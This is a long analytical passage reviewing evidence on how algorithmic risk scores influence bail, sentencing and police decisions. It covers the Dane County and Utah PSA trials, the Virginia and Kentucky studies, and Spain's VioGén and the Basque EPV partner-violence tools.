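There is good evidence of anchoring in professional judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments with written cases that found it. Albright describes a study of real cases by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. Wrongly high or low recommendations affected the sentences that judges gave. The mistakes held no information about the offenders, so a judge who knew about them would have had no reason to follow them. But the judges presumably thought the figures were correct, and may have been following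 the guidelines out of duty or caution.

Neither the experiments nor the guidelines involved risk scores, and where researchers have tested scores on lay people, the scores seem to have had little influence. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked lay people to predict rearrests and found that they did not anchor on the risk instrument's predictions. In another experiment, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving algorithmic advice. But people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, and a judge often sees the score before forming a view.

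Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. An official can miss a problem because the system gave no warning (an error of omission) or act on a warning that the rest of the file contradicts (an error of commission). *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, lists conditions that may affect how often this bias occurs, including familiarity with the system, trust in it, task difficulty and lack of time. A bail judge who has a few minutes per case seems susceptible.

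The evidence for automation bias in this field is limited, though. In two Dutch experiments, participants evaluated teachers with the help of a prediction that other evidence contradicted. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others were told it came from a human expert. The researchers found no sign of automation bias in either experiment. This leaves open whether people defer too much to advice of any kind.

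Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that existing studies do not suggest over-reliance among judges, who often override recommendations and, in Virginia, seem to have used the scores less over time. But frequent overrides do not guarantee that judges will catch errors in a score. A judge might depart from the score whenever she disagrees with the policy behind it, and still fail to notice when someone has entered the wrong criminal record.

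### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following a score when it fits what one already believes and ignoring it when it does not. Suppose the judge estimates the risk for each of two defendants at 20%, then sees that both have "high" scores. One of them matches her idea of a dangerous person, so she accepts his score, raises her estimate to 33% and detains him. She decides that the other man's score must be wrong and releases him. The advice has led her to treat the two men differently, even though their scores were the same and she had rated them equally before seeing them.

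The second Dutch experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. When the researchers later repeated the test with civil servants, the pattern did not appear. The Netherlands had just been through a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made the officials more cautious.

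Green and Chen describe an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in simulated cases. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in the Virginia courts that responded most to the scores were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

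Judges can use a score unevenly for reasons other than prejudice. Virginia's judges also tended to be lenient with young defendants who had high scores, in keeping with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. They may have believed the scores but thought that the defendants' youth mattered more.

### Giving risk more weight

A score might also make people care more about risk, even if it does not change how risky they think someone is. Most studies cannot detect this because they record only final decisions. Green and Chen designed an experiment with 2,140 lay participants in the United States to separate changes in how people estimate risk from changes in how much they care about it.

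About half the participants dealt with defendants awaiting trial and the rest with applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, some saw a risk score, given as a percentage with no recommendation, and some did not. Three quarters of the participants each decided 30 cases, such as whether to detain or release a defendant. The others each predicted the risk for 40 people and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Green and Chen used these predictions to estimate how risky each person seemed to the participants making decisions. They gave each participant only one of the two tasks, because estimating a risk would itself have drawn attention to it.

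In the pretrial setting, the score made decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk. Each extra 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60%. In a simulation that isolated this change, detention fell for both Black and white defendants, but it fell more for white defendants, widening the gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

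In the loans experiment, seeing the score reduced participants' average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the rejection rate barely changed, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. When participants perceived a 30% risk, their chance of rejecting the loan was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more averse to risk. They estimate that the rejection rate would have fallen to about 15% if the score had changed only participants' predictions.

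Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. A score could likewise have affected Loomis's sentence without Horne noticing.

The experiment has two weaknesses besides its use of lay people. Only the participants who made predictions had a financial reason to pay attention to the score. If the participants who made decisions largely ignored it, their rejection rate would not have changed, and the comparison would have made them look more averse to risk. The pretrial result is harder to explain this way, but it is also less clearly a harm. A steeper response to risk brings people closer to the judge in the model, who applies one threshold to everybody. Whether that improves decisions depends on how much weight other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty, should carry.

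### Deciding which cases a person sees

All these mechanisms require someone to look at the case, but a score can also determine whether anyone does. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 benefit claims and has enough staff to check 100 for fraud. If it sends them the 100 claims with the highest scores, the score alone determines which 900 go unchecked. The staff can clear a claimant whom the score wrongly flagged, but they cannot catch fraud in a claim they never see. Even if they overruled the score in half the cases they checked, the score alone would still have settled the other 90% of claims.

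Skipping a fraud check does a claimant no harm, but the same arrangement can hurt people when an employer or lender automatically rejects the lowest-scoring applicants and has staff consider the rest. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale point out that a process can have adequate human input overall while some people get none. They also argue that an early automated step can rule out outcomes before a human decides. In a Jotwell review of the article, Mireille Hildebrandt adds that this sorting mostly happens out of sight, which makes it harder for those affected to contest.

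Binns and Veale make a legal argument from simplified examples and do not measure how often such filtering changes outcomes. The Legal Action Group describes a real case, an automated tool that the UK Home Office uses to sort notices of marriage and civil partnership and decide which couples to investigate. In *Explaining algorithms and automation*, Binns (2019) uses the example of an official inspection of visa processing in Croydon and Istanbul to warn that "upstream automation may fetter downstream discretion".

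## How much do judges' decisions change when they see a score?

When a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the decision matched its recommendation in 75.5% of cases. When the judge did not see the PSA, the decision still matched what it would have recommended in 69.9% of cases. An agreement rate alone does not measure the effect of the score, because a judge and a formula that both use the criminal record will often reach the same answer separately.

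### Agreement without influence

The Dane County figures come from a randomised trial. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. Imai and colleagues explain that prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because a clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew them in advance. The interim data cover 1,891 people, each at their first arrest in the study period.

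Because the two groups were formed at random, they should be alike except in whether the judge saw the PSA. The 69.9% therefore estimates how often the judge would have agreed with the PSA without seeing it, and only the gap between the groups reflects its influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate the gap at 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. Without the PSA, the judge disagreed with its recommendation in about 30% of cases, and showing it to the judge reduced those disagreements by nearly a fifth.

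Judges who did not receive the PSA made decisions that matched its recommendations 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report this as the rate at which judges who received the PSA followed its recommendations.

The gap can understate how many decisions changed, because it is a net figure. Suppose that in 100 cases the PSA leads a judge to switch to its recommendation nine times and away from it three times, perhaps because she distrusts lenient advice about violent charges. Agreement rises by six points, although twelve decisions have changed. Nobody can count those twelve, because the same judge never decides the same case both with and without the score. The gap also misses changes in the amount of bail, since bail of $200 and bail of $5,000 both count as agreement with a recommendation of cash bail.

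The published counts show a further way to miss an effect:

| Decision | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, where the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Signature bond, where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The PSA made the judge harsher towards some people and more lenient towards others. These shifts almost cancelled out, so a researcher who compared only the overall use of cash bail would have concluded that the PSA had no effect on the judge's decisions.

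The PSA may also have widened the gap between men and women. In Imai and colleagues' data, 79% of women received a signature bond without the PSA and 84% with it, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, and differences of this size could easily be chance. The PSA does not use gender, so if the pattern is real, it must come from differences between men's and women's records or from how the judge used the scores.

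### Errors that nobody can see

It is harder to tell whether the PSA improved the decisions, because of the selective labels problem. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether an algorithm would choose borrowers better than its loan officers did. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, but there were no such records for loans the officers had refused.

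A judge may require cash bail because of something the data do not contain, such as a detail in the police officer's account. Researchers could therefore be wrong to assume that, without the cash requirement, the defendant would have behaved like released people with the same record.

Randomisation solves part of the problem. Because people were assigned at random, the share who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same in both halves of the trial, although that share is unknown. Each of these people received either a signature bond, in which case researchers can see that they stayed out of trouble, or cash bail, which was unnecessary. So if the share who received a signature bond and stayed out of trouble is one percentage point higher in one half, the share who received unnecessary cash bail should be about one point lower. Researchers can therefore estimate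 the difference in unnecessary cash bail between the halves, but not how common it was in either.

In the first version of the trial data, which Imai and colleagues analysed, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) received a signature bond and had no new arrest when the judge did not have the PSA. When the judge had it, the figure was 503 of 948 (53.1%). Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Releases followed by a new arrest, which can be observed directly, fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

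The newest published analysis, from September 2025, uses slightly updated data and reaches the same result. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in unnecessary cash bail, in releases followed by a new arrest, or in the two errors combined. They describe their results as an illustration of the method because the data are still interim. The method also assumes that the PSA affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision, which could be false if a judge told a defendant about his score.

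### The PSA alone and a language model alone

The PSA never decided a case by itself in Dane County, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate how it would have done. Some people whom the judge did not release would have been released under the PSA, and nobody knows whether they would have been arrested again. Assuming that all of them would have been gives the worst possible result for the PSA, and assuming that none would have been gives the best. Data from both halves of the trial narrow this range.

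Even at the end of the range most favourable to the PSA, following it would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The data were too uncertain to show whether it would have led to more or fewer releases followed by a new arrest. The judge's decisions were better if one considers an unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. For lower ratios, the data do not show which was better, but the PSA did not do better under any of the weightings that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried.

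They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 would also have imposed far more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. It is well behind current models and had only those few facts, so the result is weak evidence of what a newer model could do with the whole file.

A harsh recommendation does less harm when the judge is free to reject it. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, but the judge who saw that recommendation still released nearly half of those people. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a simple rule for when to show a judge the PSA. The best one was to show it only for people who had a violence flag and fairly high scores on both six-level scales. It would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

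### The full Dane County trial

The trial continued until the end of 2019, and researchers then followed the defendants for two years. Court commissioners, whom most of the research papers call judges, hold these first hearings. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that the PSA shifted the commissioners' decisions towards its recommendations by a modest but statistically significant amount.

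The shift was larger for some people than the overall figures. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, 58% received a signature bond when the commissioner did not see the PSA and 45% when the commissioner did. Most of that difference went to bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30%. The county's rule began to recommend cash bail at a score of 5, the threshold that the 21-year-old shoplifter crossed because of his age. The commissioner saw the score and the recommendation together, so the trial cannot show which of them affected the decisions.

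None of this significantly affected what happened later. There was a new arrest or citation in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The PSA did not separate risky from safe defendants well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail also seems to have deterred few people. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would have misbehaved on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, changing bail decisions could have done little to change behaviour, even with a better instrument.

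The lack of an effect on crime is therefore weak evidence about whether the PSA influenced decisions. Crime might have been much the same if a commissioner had followed the PSA in every case, even though this would have made a difference to the people who had to find money for bail.

The design could also hide the score's influence. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the analysed data came from a single judge who saw the PSA in only half the cases. People like to treat similar cases consistently, so a judge who has scores for only half the defendants may rely on the information she has for all of them and largely ignore the score. Raji and Liu model a judge who follows recommendations only once she has seen them in more than a certain share of her cases. If that share were 60%, a trial that showed her the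 score in half her cases would find no effect, even though she would follow it every time if she saw it in all of them.

The judge could also have learned from the scored cases how the PSA weighs a record and used that knowledge in the cases without scores, which would make decisions in the two groups more alike than if the judge had never seen a score. No one has shown that either of these happened. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted their analysis to first arrests partly to limit such spillovers, and they cite evidence consistent with no spillovers. The trial still measures the effect of showing the PSA in half of cases, while the counties that have adopted it want to know the effect of showing it in every case.

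### Utah, where judges saw only paper

A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, suggests that the size of the gap in Dane County was not peculiar to one judge. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 people at their first arrest. In Utah, a judge makes the first bail decision without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor any lawyer speaks. She reads the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and can search the criminal record online. In the trial, judges also saw the PSA for a random half of the defendants.

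Judges released 18.3% of people without requiring cash when they didn't see the PSA, and 23.6% when they did. That is an increase of more than a quarter at this stage, far larger than chance would explain in a trial of this size. The PSA shifted decisions toward release because Utah's judges were much harsher than its recommendations. Even when they saw the PSA, they required cash from most of the people it recommended releasing.

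Based on the published figures, decisions in Utah matched the recommendation in about 42% of cases without the PSA and about 48% with it. In Dane County, the rate with the PSA was 75.5%, but the gap between the groups was also about six points. The lower agreement rate in Utah therefore does not show that the PSA had far less influence there.

Whether the extra releases were an improvement depends on how one weighs cash bail against crime. The more harm Imai, Shin and colleagues attribute to requiring cash, the more often decisions made with the PSA are better than those made without it. The PSA also covered only people who had no out-of-state records or whose out-of-state records the software could read, so the results may not extend to defendants whose records are more scattered across states.

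### Virginia: large effects at the line, none in total

Virginia's courts began using risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s but did not randomise their use, so Stevenson and Doleac compared people whose scores fell just above and just below a cut-off. People convicted of a nonviolent felony received a recommendation of diversion, a sentence without jail or prison, only if their points were below the cut-off. People close to the cut-off on either side are nearly identical in risk, so a sudden jump in sentences there must come largely from the recommendation. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

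People just below the line were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders who scored just above a cut-off could be given a longer recommended sentence. They were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. Judges still used their discretion, and fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion received it.

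This comparison shows the recommendation's effect only near the line. To estimate the effect of the whole policy, Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed for people who became eligible for a score with how they changed for people who did not. For nonviolent offenders as a whole, the chance of incarceration and the length of sentences stayed the same, so the scores would not have helped a state that wanted fewer people in prison. Many individual sentences did change, but judges shortened some and lengthened others.

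The reshuffling did not clearly reduce reoffending either, partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. Despite this leniency, the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%. Reoffending was also hard to predict, and even under ideal conditions, the models that Stevenson and Doleac tested explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

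The racial effects differed from court to court. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened the gap between Black and white defendants, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. But the gap grew in the courts where judges responded most to a low score. Over time, judges across the state appeared to use the scores less.

These figures come from the 2019 working paper. Stevenson and Doleac reach the same main conclusions in the 2024 journal version: judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, with no detectable gain in public safety or drop in incarceration. They add that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people.

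### Kentucky: a change that wore off

Megan Stevenson studied the results of Kentucky's 2011 bail law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, partly because a judge's bail decision doesn't by itself determine whether a person is released. Both changes then shrank as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

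Together with the evidence from Virginia, this is evidence against the common fear that officials rely more on scores as they get used to them. It does not show that the scores stop mattering, because court records look much the same whether a judge has lost interest in the instrument or has learned roughly what scores it gives and absorbed that into her own practice.

The leniency that Albright found under the same law was uneven. In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), she found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation of release for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges in whiter counties also changed their practice more than judges elsewhere. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends between regions. The two results may be compatible, because her adjustment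 removes much of any disparity that arises because some counties responded more than others, even though such a disparity still affects Black defendants in counties that hardly changed.

### Who overrides well?

When judges override a risk score, they may make a better decision or a worse one. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 American bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025) to find out which happens more often. Courts had assigned cases to these judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. This let the researchers compare the judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved, despite the selective labels problem. In the 2023 working version, they reported that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better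 than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

Both groups of judges used information beyond the score, and the difference between them seems to lie in how well they chose it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few judges.

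The Dane County data also contain no evidence that the judge was good at choosing when to disagree with the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond. Seeing the PSA did not clearly improve the judge's decisions in either group.

In real courts, researchers can rarely change one fact about a defendant and keep everything else the same. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan did so on paper, in the experiment with 340 judges in which a risk assessment raised the chance of prison for a poor defendant and lowered it for a well-off one. They varied both the defendant's circumstances and whether the judge saw the risk assessment. If they had varied only the assessment and averaged over both kinds of defendant, the opposite shifts would have offset each other and the assessment would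 have seemed to matter much less.

Written cases have limits, because no judge in the experiment had to face the defendant, or press coverage if he reoffended. Still, real judges' departures from recommendations are also related to social circumstances. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the 2024 study of Virginia, employment and marital status helped to predict when judges would depart from the advice, along with age and race.

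### How far the finding of modest effects extends

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is true of the overall results in the studies they trust most.

Older studies suggest a larger effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where courts used risk assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small, but with a reduction of that size, a court that had incarcerated half of its defendants would now incarcerate about 39%. The figure deserves less weight because Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. A county that introduces a risk assessment instrument often introduces other reforms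 with it, and a simple before-and-after comparison includes their effects in the estimate for the instrument.

The review's finding of no over-reliance is less well supported, because a judge could override a third of all recommendations and still accept most of the mistaken ones. To test for over-reliance, researchers would have to know which recommendations were mistaken, or insert mistakes deliberately. Neither the PSA trials nor the Virginia study did this.

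The review also covers few places. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi used targeted rather than exhaustive searches, and acknowledge that the best research concerns a handful of instruments, overwhelmingly in the United States. American judges are unusually free to reject a score, and many have years of experience with the decision. An official who must justify each override to a supervisor, or who has little information besides the score, could respond quite differently. In the Utah trial, which came too late for the review, judges had no hearing and little information on file, and the PSA changed the overall release rate by more than five points. In Dane County, the rate barely changed. The larger effect in Utah may be because judges had less information, but their decisions were also much further from the recommendations to begin with, which may explain the difference just as well.

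A score can change many close decisions and still have a small average effect. Suppose that a court hears 1,000 cases and the judge has no real doubt about 900 of them. If the score changes the decision in half of the remaining 100, it changes 5% of all decisions and 50% of the close ones. If 25 of those changes are towards bail and 25 towards release, the court's total use of bail stays the same. The Dane County and Virginia results follow this pattern, with large shifts for people near a cut-off and little or no change in the total.

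In one close case, heard in Dane County in May 2018, the defendant faced several misdemeanour charges, including an alleged assault, and had missed a court date. The Associated Press (2019) reported that after the lawyers argued about cash bail, Commissioner Brian Asmus said, "Well, I think it's a close call," and announced that he would order a signature bond and "go along with" the PSA. Two months later, according to PBS Wisconsin, the man came to court with no new crimes on his record, but by October he had broken his promise.

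Officials rarely say so openly that a score changed their decision, and even Asmus might have chosen the signature bond without it. The trial can show that seeing the PSA changed the commissioner's decision for at least about 13 of every 100 people with a new-arrest score of 5, but not which people they were. A defendant who appeals, as Loomis did, has to show that the score decided his own case, and a statistical result of this kind cannot establish that.

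## When do police and caseworkers follow the score?

Spanish police use a computed score to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. A 2014 study found that officers kept the computed risk level in about 95% of cases. This alone does not prove that they deferred to the score, because, like the judge in Dane County, they might often have reached the same answer without it. Nobody has measured how often they would have.

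### VioGén: from questionnaire to police protection

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. According to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026), police have since made almost nine million assessments. Active cases rose from 55,000 in 2018 to 107,000 in September 2026.

The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) is the ministry's current protocol. An officer, never the woman herself, fills in a form about the violence, the man and her situation. The officer should compare her account with witnesses and documents, then mark each indicator "yes", "no" or "not known". The software weights the answers and assigns a risk level of low, medium, high or extreme. The officer must complete the assessment before the woman leaves the station, but can redo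 it for up to 72 hours as more information comes in.

Each level carries compulsory protection measures. At "extreme", police guard the woman around the clock. After the first follow-up, officers must reassess her within 72 hours at "extreme", seven days at "high" and 30 days at "medium". Women at the lowest levels mostly get follow-up calls. Officers can add other measures, but a low level doesn't oblige them to.

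Under the protocol, the officer may raise the level if there are signs of danger that the form does not capture, but may not lower it.

### What the 95% figure can show

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, attributes the 95% figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona and concludes from it that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm (*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, 2024). A decade after that study, a New York Times investigation republished by The Star gave the same figure and attributed it to officials. The officials may have been repeating the 2014 study, in which case the best-known figure about VioGén describes how officers used the system in its first seven years.

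Officers can raise the software's risk level but not lower it, so those who think it is too high are counted as agreeing with it. Suppose that officers working alone would choose the software's level in 80 of 100 cases, a lower level in 15 and a higher one in 5. If they raise the level in those 5 cases, the agreement rate is 95%, even though they never deferred when they had a choice. The rate is also 95% if they think the level is too low in 25 cases but raise it in only 5. The published figure therefore doesn't show how often officers defer to the software when they could overrule it.

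Officers also answer the questions that the score is based on. One question asks whether the man has shown controlling behaviour, and an officer who already thinks the woman is in danger may be more likely to tick "yes". The score will then tend to match the officer's existing view.

There are still reasons to suspect that officers defer to the score. According to The Star, a police union said that officers in many provinces were overwhelmed, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (Catanzaro, 2020) reports complaints that few officers have enough training in partner violence to question the result. The software's risk level also stands unless an officer changes it.

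The formula can determine what happens even if officers think for themselves. In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, for the risk of a lethal attack, which can automatically raise a woman's risk level. Catanzaro reports that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. If officers could not lower those levels, many women would have become entitled to more protection even if the officer handling their case disagreed.

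### Killings after a low score

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the officers accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

The Times looked for similar cases in reports from a Spanish judicial agency. The reports gave the risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. For 55 of the women, the level was "negligible" or "low". The ministry would not release the levels of all 247 women killed since 2007 after an assessment.

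The levels may still have been informative despite the 55 deaths. About 83% of the women with active cases in 2024 were at the two lowest levels, compared with 56% of the women killed. On those figures, women at "medium" or above were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women at lower levels. The comparison is rough because the killings came from earlier years, and police protection may have saved some of the women at higher levels. More than half of the deaths were still at the two lowest levels because most of the women were there.

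The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. It also said that only about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were killed after an assessment, and that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%. The protection, or other changes since 2007, could explain that fall as much as the scoring does.

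These deaths are better evidence about the score than about whether officers defer to it. Blaming deference would require knowing that an officer saw the danger and left the risk level unchanged. In Hemid's case, the officers may not have seen it. Her neighbours and staff at her children's school said that police had not interviewed them, though the school had noticed signs of trouble. Hemid was tired and wanted to end her own interview. An officer who knows only what is on the form has little basis for overriding the score.

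### What judges do with VioGén's levels

The software produces a report for the judge and the prosecutor that lists the answer to every indicator and the final risk level. The judge then decides whether to order the man to stay away.

In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk properly. As with Loomis, nobody can be sure the judge would have decided differently without the score, but the facts in front of the judge were more alarming than the rating. In El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026), a ministry expert calls attempted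 strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence in cases involving physical violence. The ministry was still planning to add it to the form.

Another judge used the score in a decision about the risk to children, which it did not measure. Catanzaro describes a psychologist in Castellón, Itziar P., who had recorded her husband's threats and told police in 2018 that he had slapped their six-year-old. VioGén, which rates the risk of further violence against a partner, rated hers as low. She asked a judge to stop him from seeing their two daughters, and the judge refused, partly because of that rating. Seven months later he killed both girls. The ministry did not add a warning about children at risk until the following year.

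Judges do depart from the score, however. Hemid got a restraining order a few days after VioGén rated her risk as low. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, said she sometimes grants orders to women at the lowest levels and sometimes finds no danger to women at "medium" or "high". Her account is useful, but it describes her own reasoning, as did Horne's statement that COMPAS had made no difference.

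In January 2025 a judge in the same city refused a restraining order to Lina, a woman whom VioGén had rated "medium" risk. She died in a fire at her home three weeks later, and police arrested her former partner. The BBC did not get permission to interview the judge. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, said nobody had systematically studied how VioGén influences courts or police.

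Police may also not change what they do when a judge disagrees with the score. Hemid's husband largely ignored the order, according to her family and friends. Her brother-in-law said he had asked her lawyer for help and was told that the police would not act because "it has a low risk score". Under the current protocol, if a court orders protection for a woman rated "low", police must reassess her within 15 days of the first assessment.

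### The 2025 overhaul

A new version, VioGén 2, has been running since October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The government presented the overhaul in January 2025, after the Times investigation, though officials told the newspaper they had planned it long before (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The new protocol took effect in mid-2025.

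The most visible change was the removal of the "negligible" level, which Eticas says had covered 45% of cases. According to the protocol, the label seemed to conflict with later events, since some women rated "negligible" went on to suffer serious attacks. Such cases are now rated "low", which the protocol defines as the risk to an average woman in a population of victims. An officer or judge is less likely to read "low" as no danger. The new label does not make the estimate more accurate, though the extra information officers must now enter could. Officers have much the same discretion as before, since they may still raise the level but not lower it, and the measures attached to it are still compulsory.

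In October 2026 the regional government of Madrid demanded an urgent review. Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026) reports the government's figures, which show that four of the eight women killed by partners or former partners in the region in 2025 were in VioGén, all rated "low" risk. A regional minister concluded that the algorithms "do not work". Four deaths are too few to measure accuracy, and some may have come before the new protocol. The figures are more useful for understanding resources. Only 132 of Madrid's 12,851 active cases, about 1%, were rated "high" or "extreme", and the region had roughly one protection officer for every 100 women. If officers moved another 1% of the women up to those levels, the number needing the closest protection would roughly double.

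The ministry is preparing a new risk model, with indicators such as attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy and digital harassment. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that the next government will have to launch it. Fernando Miró, who directs the university centre working on the update, told El Español (*VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas*, 2026) that the ministry would not allow an algorithm to decide on its own. The present rules already meet that condition formally, although officers leave nearly every risk level unchanged.

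### The Basque Country: a score without its answers

The Basque police adopted their own instrument, the EPV, in 2009 because they had too few specialists to assess partner violence. An officer scores 20 items, such as very intense jealousy or the use of weapons, and the total indicates the risk of severe violence. The police send the result to a judge with their report. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) examines what happens next. The research team included a Basque judge, and the paper quotes one judge at length about their experience.

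The judge receives the score without an explanation of how the police arrived at it. The file may also contain statements from the woman and the man, but some judges have to decide on protective measures within an hour. VioGén's report to the court shows which indicators the officer marked "not known", but the Basque score, the EPV, does not come with this information. A revised version of the EPV replaces blank items with averages, and the judge cannot tell whether the total is based on 20 answers or far fewer.

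The developers built the EPV from 1,081 men whose partners had reported them to the police, so a low score means low risk compared with other reported men. A judge could easily misread it as meaning hardly any risk.

The EPV's developers tested how well its original items reproduced the labels, severe or less severe, that police had given cases when the women reported them. At the proposed cut-off of 10 points, the tool missed 140 of the 269 severe cases (52%) and wrongly flagged 151 of the 812 less severe ones. Valdivia and colleagues call this a serious danger to women, and they are right that a judge should know about it. But the figures don't measure how well the EPV predicts later violence, and Valdivia and colleagues found few studies that compare its scores with later violence.

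A judge quoted in the paper once received a low score for a man who was stalking his former wife and their daughter. The man had made no death threats, and the EPV included no question about stalking. The judge considered the risk high. He had repeatedly tried and failed to find out what such scores were based on. He also described how a defence lawyer could use the rating against him by saying, "look, the police say the risk is low".

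This judge noticed the conflict because the facts were in the police report. Valdivia and colleagues give no figures on how often judges follow the EPV, and one judge's resistance doesn't show what others do. His account suggests that a judge who rejects the score has to argue against what looks like expert opinion, which nobody in the courtroom can question as they could a human expert.

### RisCanvi: an audit and a reply

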